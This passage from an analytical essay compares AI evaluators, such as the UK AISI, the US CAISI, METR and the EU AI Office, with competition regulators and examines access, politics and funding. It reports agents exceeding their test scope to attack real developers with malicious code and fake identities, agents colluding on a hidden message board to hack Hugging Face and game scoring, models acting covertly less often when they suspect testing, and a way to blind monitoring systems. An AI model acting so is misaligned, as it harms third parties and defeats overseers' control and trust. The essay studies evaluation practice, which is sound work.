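The authority did much worse in court. By 2004 judges had not upheld any of its sanctions against Telmex, the landline monopoly, and it had collected only 19% of the fines it had imposed. It lost some cases because Mexican law makes it easy for companies to challenge official decisions on procedural grounds, and others because it acted hastily. In one major case, the authority's president refused to give the defence some internal records because he didn't want to waste time, and the authority lost four years later. The authority had increased Telcel's fine for being a repeat offender, although the conduct behind the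 second offence came before the first. In 2012 it withdrew the fine and accepted promises about Telcel's future behaviour instead.

This is close to what Kovacic would predict, though a defeat on procedure doesn't show that the company was innocent. Cases that the authority had chosen partly for show also helped it get better at detecting price-fixing, because the headlines led Congress to strengthen its powers. Congress let it raid offices without warning, impose larger fines and offer leniency to cartel members who confess. The authority then used these powers against large cartels, and the courts have upheld almost all of those decisions.

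Arslan's interviews can't show how much an agency's output changes when criticism increases, but Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Selective Performance Response* offers some evidence from Centrelink, which pays social benefits in Australia and is not a competition agency. The paper compares press coverage of Centrelink between 2000 and 2010 with its output in fighting benefit fraud. As coverage became more negative, the agency produced more, but only after years in which the press had covered it heavily. It also responded more strongly to negative coverage when its output was below average.

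Officials may have worked harder because low output exposed them to criticism. Unusually low output tends to recover anyway, but that wouldn't explain why the recovery depended on the press. However, the study measured how much anti-fraud work Centrelink did, and more of it could mean more fraud caught, more mistaken suspicions or both. Outsiders would be just as unsure what it meant if an AI institute published more reports after bad press.

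### The CMA's ten-to-one target

A government can ask an agency to estimate how much good its cases do instead of counting them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), for example, must deliver direct financial benefits to consumers of at least ten times its cost to taxpayers, measured over three years, according to a British paper for the OECD (2023). In its latest assessment, the CMA (2026) reported average benefits of about £3.3 billion a year and costs of £133.6 million, a ratio of 24.7 to 1.

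For each case, CMA staff usually multiply three numbers:

- the annual sales that the case affects
- the price rise, or equivalent harm, that the CMA ended or prevented
- the number of years the harm would otherwise have lasted.

They then discount future savings by 3.5% a year. Suppose the CMA stops an agreement between companies with sales of £200 million a year, and the agreement had raised prices by 5%. Customers save £10 million a year. If staff assume the agreement would have lasted three more years, the total saving is about £29 million after discounting. If they assume six, it is about £55 million.

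Staff make these estimates as soon as a case ends, so the estimates are nearly always predictions. When staff lack evidence about prices, they use rules of thumb that the CMA describes as conservative. The CMA doesn't publish its estimates for individual cases. It has an outside economist review them, but did not ask him to assess assumptions that came from the original investigations, such as the size of the affected market.

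The method's strengths are that it gives the CMA a reason to work on large markets and lasting problems, and that it accounts for some false alarms. Merging companies often settle the CMA's concerns after a short first review, before anyone knows whether a full investigation would have confirmed them. The CMA currently counts only half of the estimated benefit from these settlements, because its full investigations have recently confirmed the concerns in half of comparable cases.

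But the CMA's ratio does not fall if the agency approves a merger that later raises prices or never notices a cartel. The ratio also leaves out deterrence, which is hard to measure but which the CMA believes is worth several times the direct savings. As a result, a case about vehicle recycling added nothing to the ratio, although it produced £77 million of the year's £78.2 million in fines. The CMA had not found that the conduct was still going on when it opened the case, so it counted no direct savings. Judged by fines, this would look like by far the CMA's most important competition case of the year.

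The 2026 assessment was the first to include about 200 warning or advisory letters to companies, some cartel members' confessions that the CMA had not pursued, and one piece of guidance. Without them, the ratio would have been 21.5 to 1. The difference implies that these additions benefited consumers by roughly £1.25 billion in one year, compared with an annual average of £750 million for all the CMA's merger work.

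Counting letters partly answers Kovacic's complaint that agencies get no credit for work outside the courts. A letter takes little work and may end a bad practice years before a lawsuit would. But the CMA acknowledges that it knows less about the effects of letters than about those of formal cases, and an agency that needed a better ratio could easily send more letters. There is no sign that the CMA needed to, since its ratio was already double its target without them.

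The ratio does little to encourage the investments Kovacic wanted, because the CMA's spending on training or research counts as a cost immediately, while the benefits may not appear for years.

### Checking old decisions

An agency can also check later whether its decision was right. In a merger retrospective, economists look at a merger that went ahead and estimate what would have happened without it. Farrell, Pautler and Vita (2009), in *Economics at the FTC*, describe an early attempt in which the agency reviewed four mergers from the late 1980s that it had nearly challenged. It found no harmful price rises. Farrell and colleagues are sceptical of reviews that rely on industry interviews, because the evidence is subjective and there is no rigorous way to tell what prices would have been without the merger.

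Michael Vita and Seth Sacher used a better method to study a 1990 merger between two hospitals in Santa Cruz, California. They compared the change in prices there with the change at a group of similar hospitals. After the merger, prices rose significantly at both the hospital that had bought the other and its main rival. Weaker competition explains both increases. If the merged hospital had simply improved its care and charged more for it, the rival would have had little reason to raise its own prices.

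Hospital retrospectives later changed what the FTC could do. Courts had assumed that where some patients already travelled far for treatment, many others would do the same if local prices rose. *Retrospectives at the FTC*, published by the FTC, explains that the agency decided in 2002 to test its assumptions about hospital markets against what had happened after real mergers. In 2004 it challenged a merger near Chicago completed four years earlier, and it won in 2007 with data showing that prices had risen substantially. According to *From Rockford to Joplin and Back Again*, this win laid a strong foundation for challenging hospital mergers before they happened.

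That result suited the FTC because it supported tougher enforcement, but other results were less comfortable. Orley Ashenfelter and the FTC economist Daniel Hosken studied five completed mergers between makers of consumer products such as motor oil and breakfast cereal, and found price increases after four of them. Farrell and colleagues think such retrospectives find higher prices more than half the time. Researchers tend to pick the close calls, so this doesn't mean that regulators wrongly approve half of all mergers. A random sample would give a better estimate of how often an agency misses a harmful merger.

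Retrospectives are worse at finding false alarms, because when an agency blocks a merger, nobody can observe the prices the merged company would have charged. An FTC economist studied the baby food industry eight years after the agency stopped Heinz from merging with a competitor, Beech-Nut. Real prices had not changed, but the market leader's share of traditional jarred food sales had grown from 72% to 80%. Those facts don't show whether the merger would have produced a stronger competitor or higher prices.

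Reviewing past decisions can also be painful for an agency. In 2004 Congress's auditors reported that five of seven oil mergers reviewed by the FTC had led to substantial price increases. Kovacic recalls that no issue took up more attention during his time at the agency. He considers the study unsound, and Farrell and colleagues found it unconvincing. The FTC's economists found no significant price increases in the oil mergers they studied. They may well be right, but they were examining their employer's decisions. The agency later expanded its retrospective programme anyway, partly to learn whether it had been too permissive, according to an FTC announcement.

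An AI evaluator could do the equivalent by retesting the same version of a model a year later, using better methods and whatever people had learned about its misuse. If the first test had found 6 serious flaws and the second found 9 more, the first test found at most 40% of the model's serious flaws, and less if both tests missed others. This would be simpler than studying a hospital merger, because a stored model doesn't change and the evaluator wouldn't need a comparison group. But for most commercial models, the developer would have to keep the old version and give the evaluator access to it again.

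## What pressures do government AI institutes face?

The British and American institutes have no power to demand models, so they depend on developers for access before release, and a developer can end that access at any time. Both institutes also sit inside government departments, whose ministers can change the institutes' names and priorities. The EU AI Office has legal powers over developers, but it also answers to politicians.

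| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Part of a ministry | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Part of the European Commission |
| Own power to demand a model | No | No | Yes |
| Name in 2024 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute | EU AI Office |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | EU AI Office |

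AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for ministers, unlike an independent regulator's staff. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that AISI would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had already put both safety and security in scope. AISI has also kept working on other subjects. Since the announcement, it has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters and why they flatter their users, and it has funded 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue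 the goals their developers intend.

The American change was more pointed. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its latest name follows President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" at a briefing about a nationwide halt to flights. Renaming the centre doesn't make its testing worse, but the centre is evidently close to the White House, and ABC News said in 2026 that its staff were reporting to the White House.

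### The July 2026 testing incident

In July 2026 AISI had to answer for its own conduct. Its *Incident Report*, released on 4 August, concerns a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. They switched off the developers' misuse filters and gave the agents open internet access to see the most that a capable attacker could get from the models.

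In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

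The behaviour began on 25 July. Staff found it through a security alert on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI told the public a week later and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them.

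On 23 October the AI Security Institute followed up with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project, and drew wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight. In August the institute could not yet tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

Much of AISI's response looks like candour. The institute admitted mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered for themselves:

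- In some runs, staff had set up the instructions wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope.
- AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

AISI also conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding. It planned an independent review by METR and began to audit its past tests for similar behaviour. The old transcripts contained close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An institute concerned mainly with its image would have little reason to look for more of its own failures.

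But the same account also contains a good deal of self-defence. AISI said near the top that it had contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, but didn't mention the three days before that until much later. It called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". It wrote that it had found the behaviour through its own procedures, but acknowledged elsewhere that the alert came from general security monitoring. It said its settings "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations", which is the kind of defence Hood describes. It also presented a failure of containment as a discovery, by describing the agents' conduct as precisely what AISI exists to uncover.

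AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret anyway, because the agent had left its malicious code and messages on GitHub, a public website, and AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted. iTnews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their own incidents on 21 and 30 July. Those disclosures probably made it less embarrassing for AISI to disclose a third.

Commentators disagreed about who was to blame. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) led with models that "went rogue", while the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies".

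Either honesty or a wish to limit the damage would have led AISI to disclose the incident. Its detailed admissions suggest honesty, because AISI could have left most of them out without anyone noticing. METR's review could be more conclusive, but in August AISI was still working out the review's scope with METR. AISI was therefore helping to set the terms of its own examination, much as developers do when they hire an evaluator.

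The incident may also affect what AISI's tests detect. Its highest-risk cyber tests stopped for about two months, during which developers released new models. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access but not withholding it, even though a test without access could underestimate what a real attacker can do. AISI says it wants to keep its tests realistic, and tighter controls were clearly necessary. But an accident with a live connection is more likely to become public than a flaw that a more restricted test misses.

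### Seventeen days without the newest models

AISI was still repairing its security when it lost access to some of the newest models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

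A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House also wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, which is a reasonable worry about a model that is good at finding security holes. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

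Kommersant, citing Politico, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited AISI's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The order of events is slightly unclear. Kommersant puts this restriction after the White House request, but Kelly counted the September refusal as Anthropic's second within a month. The first refusal may have followed an earlier, unreported request, since the policy supposedly covered every new model. Anthropic may also have hesitated to give a powerful model to an institute whose containment had just failed. Both explanations are guesses.

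The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), credits work with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the restriction may have lasted longer.

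AISI could conclude that the US government, which it doesn't answer to, can end its access overnight. It would then have a reason to avoid displeasing that government as well as the developers, even if its director cared only about finding risks.

Suppose that each model AISI tests before release brings the public a benefit of *V*, even if the results stay private, and that publishing an embarrassing result brings an additional benefit of *b*. If publishing raises the probability of losing access by Δ*q*, and the loss would cover *N* models, AISI should publish only when

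*b* > Δ*q* × *N* × *V*.

If publishing makes a loss of access 10 percentage points more likely and eight models are at stake, publishing is worthwhile only if its added benefit, *b*, exceeds 0.8*V*, or 80% of the value of a private evaluation. A director acting in the public interest might well decide not to publish.

But Δ*q* is only the increase in risk that publishing causes, and the September dispute is weak evidence about that. US officials cited the companies' nationality and the security of American systems, not anything AISI had found. If Washington might cut off access whatever AISI publishes, gentler reports would do little to protect that access. If publishing raises the risk by one percentage point, *b* needs to exceed only 0.08*V*.

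During the dispute, on 28 September, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation showing that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI was more conciliatory after access returned. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, it wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI has no power to mandate requirements, so this may have been a statement of fact. On the same day, Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

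Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI make itself useful in ways that depend less on early access, such as helping to set requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, or researching how to verify developers' claims. This would give AISI less to lose in another dispute. But the new work could also take skilled staff away from the tests most likely to catch a flaw before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching those staff.

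### What AISI publishes about leading models

If fear of losing access determined what AISI published, we would expect it to have avoided embarrassing the American companies it depends on most. In its early years, it did publish little about individual models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counts only two detailed public evaluations, of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI had also tested 22 models without naming them and found ways around the safeguards of every one. Anonymous results like these alert the public to a general problem without making any particular developer answer for it.

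The government can also soften a finding when it announces it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered models released between 2022 and October 2025. In the accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government said in a single sentence that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but that "huge strides are being made". Both statements can be true, but a hurried reader will probably remember the second.

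In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published far more about named models. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which raised doubts about its own measurements as well as the models.

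AISI's most alarming result came on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated network to date, which had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

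The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own warning about this, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

The test was limited because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and the simulated company had no security team. Thesis9 also notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had promised in August to add checks that its tasks were set up correctly. Unlike the July error, which had made the task harder for the agents, this one made it easier and could have led AISI to overstate the danger.

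It is also unclear how much the December result hurt OpenAI. AISI presented it as evidence that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April, and a developer that sells a model on its abilities may not mind a government confirming them. But AISI also published evidence, about GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, of models attacking strangers or deceiving people, which is much harder to use as advertising. These reports are the best evidence that dependence on goodwill has not stopped the institute from publishing unwelcome findings.

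A dramatic result also brings AISI attention, as a famous defendant does for a competition agency. This gives the institute some reason to prefer tests likely to produce record or first-of-their-kind results. A list of its published findings doesn't show what share of problems it detects. AISI's search through its old transcripts could partly show this if the institute publishes how many cases its staff originally missed.

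The AI Security Institute's (AISI) published results also cover developers unevenly. Up to late October 2026, AISI had not named a Google model in the title or summary of any post on its blog, although it signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. The American models it named came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reason may be mundane, such as the timing of releases, and AISI wrote in December 2025 that it expected to test other companies' models. But if the most cooperative developers get most of the bad publicity, the others have a reason to cooperate less.

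### Does publication depend on the country?

The American centre's public record looks different. The table lists some of the main evaluations of named models that the two institutes have published.

| Date | Model | Developer's country | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US | Both |
| December 2024 | o1 | US | Both |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | China | US centre |
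| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | US | AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Both |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | US | AISI |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | US | AISI |

When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it reported that agents built on the most secure of them were about twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, which the AI Security Institute also lists, found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Such comparisons may reassure Americans that their companies are ahead, but they give little reason to think that the leading American models are safe.

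CAISI does test American models. Whittaker records in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI described their voluntary work with both institutes in autumn 2025. The developers made that announcement, so they could choose what to include.

Politics could explain the pattern. The centre's official remit is to scrutinise foreign systems and defend American technology, and its superiors would not welcome an embarrassing report on an American company. Access could also explain it. Anyone can download the Chinese models in question, so CAISI can publish its findings without breaching an agreement or revealing a trade secret. The government may also prefer not to tell its rivals exactly what American models can do.

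Like CAISI, Britain's AISI depends on voluntary access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, yet it has published adverse results about them. Voluntary access alone therefore doesn't prevent publication, which weakens part of the access explanation. CAISI's agreements may still be stricter about secrecy, since the early ones did not provide for public transparency. If CAISI examined a freely downloadable American model as thoroughly and publicly as it examined DeepSeek's models, politics would look like a weaker explanation.

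### Legal powers in Brussels

The EU AI Office would have more options in a dispute like the one in September. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

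The office is still part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants European companies to catch up in AI. The US government has repeatedly attacked the EU's digital rules as unfair to American firms. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could start a trade dispute, so commissioners might be reluctant to act on a finding even if the office's technical staff were sure of it.

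Compelled access may also differ from voluntary access. Developers let AISI switch off their safety filters because it is, in its own words, "a trusted testing partner". A company that expects its answers to be used in an enforcement case will probably consult its lawyers before responding and volunteer less information.

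## What pressures do private AI evaluators face?

Private evaluators can only ask a developer for access to a model, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for the work. They add that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what the public sees. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in changing this. One investigation in the summer of 2026 is a good check on their claim, because the investigators published the terms they worked under.

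### One investigation, step by step

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat.

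| Step | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | OpenAI | It brought in the outsiders while its own investigation was still going on |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on the questions | Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July |
| Time | OpenAI | Two days on site, later extended to six |
| Access | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, but no use of the main model |
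| Payment | METR set the rule on fees | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Review of the draft | OpenAI | It could remove any non-public information |
| Next invitation | OpenAI | It let both organisations back in for a three-week exercise, which METR published in October |

The agreed scope left out most of what might have embarrassed OpenAI. According to Redwood Research, the investigators did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The scope also excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI added one question, about whether the exercises themselves had contributed. The question was reasonable, since 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit in the intended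 way, but the answer also shifted some of the blame onto the benchmark.

METR knew that its investigation left a lot out. The day before its staff arrived, it had published a plan for investigations of this kind, and The Decoder reported METR's view that a full one could take weeks or months. The investigators had six days to get through over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

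OpenAI shared more data than the original terms required. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. This check let them estimate how much they had not been shown, which few evaluators can do.

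OpenAI limited publication more tightly. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning over 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public report, citing intellectual property, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They were able to state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

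A footnote to the report is the most direct evidence available that concern about future access affects what an evaluator publishes. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell what the judgement calls were, or whether a less dependent investigator would have made them differently. The motive was at least partly public-spirited, because the investigators worried about losing outside scrutiny in general as well as METR's own role in it.

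### Terms in other engagements

METR obtained better terms on publication in an earlier project. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about how they control their agents. When METR released the report, it explained that each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped negotiate the agreements. Working with four companies at once may have strengthened METR's bargaining position, because a company that insisted on a veto would have looked worse than the other three.

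Most outside testing has been shallower. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A serious flaw found at that point would have been expensive to fix, and any that arose during training or internal use could already have done damage.

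Limited access can also lower the detection rate directly, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment that edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When researchers deleted passages in which o3 suspected a test, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding what it was doing, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can't edit the reasoning would see only the 13.2% rate. Reading the reasoning isn't always enough either, because a model may not write down its suspicion. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of test awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model stated its suspicion.

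Apollo does this kind of testing professionally and would benefit from deeper access, but the o3 result doesn't depend on its interests. Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting such access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed no sensitive information had leaked.

An evaluator that is refused access has to decide how to score what it couldn't see. Buck of Redwood Research, writing on the forum LessWrong, points out that if evaluators make their best guess, a company with something to hide does better by staying quiet. If they assume the worst, they lose credibility with people who know more. His example is AI Lab Watch, a site that lost credibility with some Google DeepMind staff after it marked Google down on security for disclosing little.

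Developers also influence how evaluators test models, which can help evaluators find risks. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says it advises evaluators on drawing out a model's full abilities and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding agent. With a cruder set-up, a model might fail a long task it could otherwise finish, and the evaluator would record a dangerous ability as absent. OpenAI's advice should make such errors rarer, but the company has less reason to give equally good advice on exposing its own weaknesses.

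### Who funds the evaluators?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the broadest attempt so far to trace evaluation funding, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards (the documents developers publish about their models) to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 run by anyone else. The same few outside evaluators worked on models from several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

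The map includes only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so the real network may be denser. Developers also write the system cards, so any evaluation they chose not to cite would be missing. A simple count can also give a quick benchmark as much weight as several weeks of expert probing. So although the 68% is a fair measure of how often developers cite their own tests, it is a poor measure of how much outsiders contribute.

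The outside evaluators are also specialised. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that SecureBio assesses biological risks and Transluce emphasises methods for looking inside the model. A developer that falls out with one of them may find no equivalent, which gives the evaluator some leverage. Specialisation also makes it unlikely that anyone will repeat the evaluator's work and discover what it missed.

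Some evaluators take money directly from the developers they evaluate, as food auditors did from producers. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture as an example of work that a developer commissions and pays for. METR has chosen donations instead, though it acknowledges that companies give it free access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Less than a year earlier, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR could now easily buy the computing that OpenAI gave it in the summer, but it still couldn't buy inside access to the company.

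Evaluators may also face pressure from their donors. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, including METR, that has published conditions for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. The charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the evaluators, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded a charity that funded those companies' inspectors.

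He expects the replies that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He thinks neither reply establishes independence, because that depends on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the arrangement. He takes this test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy.

METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. In one report, it disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, finds this disclosure too mild, since an accountant would normally have to step aside after living with or dating the people they audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that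 Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. By contrast, Buck says that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive being shut out.

Bak-Coleman and Gyges show that the links exist, but not that they changed any finding. It is also unclear which way the links would bias findings. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer calm reports, while a donor who believes that AI could kill everyone might prefer alarming ones, and the same donor can hold both the shares and the belief. Among bank examiners and food auditors, neither staff moves nor the source of payment clearly explained who was lenient, which is another reason not to infer too much from ties.

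METR's treatment of Anthropic is more informative. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on the automation of AI research, and METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It said that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Anthropic could have stopped inviting METR, but in October it gave METR deeper access than before, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship in this case. Still, a complaint about weak reasoning is easier for a company to accept than a report that it had hidden a dangerous model, and nobody knows how a developer would respond to that.

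### Working inside the company

The access Anthropic granted in October was for an embedded assessment, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have worked on site for decades. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that AI developers should allow the same, because some risks depend on how a company uses and monitors its own models, which outside testers can't see.

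METR ran the first trial in March 2026, when David Rein, a member of its staff, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, though none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. In one case, changing a single setting made Anthropic's system misclassify the agents' activity, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without inside knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In the October exercise at OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood employee also spent three weeks and found new vulnerabilities.

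Developers had presumably looked for such flaws themselves, so both exercises suggest that closeness improves detection. They don't show by how much, because no remote team tried the same task and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the embedded evaluators missed.

Both companies then made further commitments in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company. They would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's access had begun by 15 October, and SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company.

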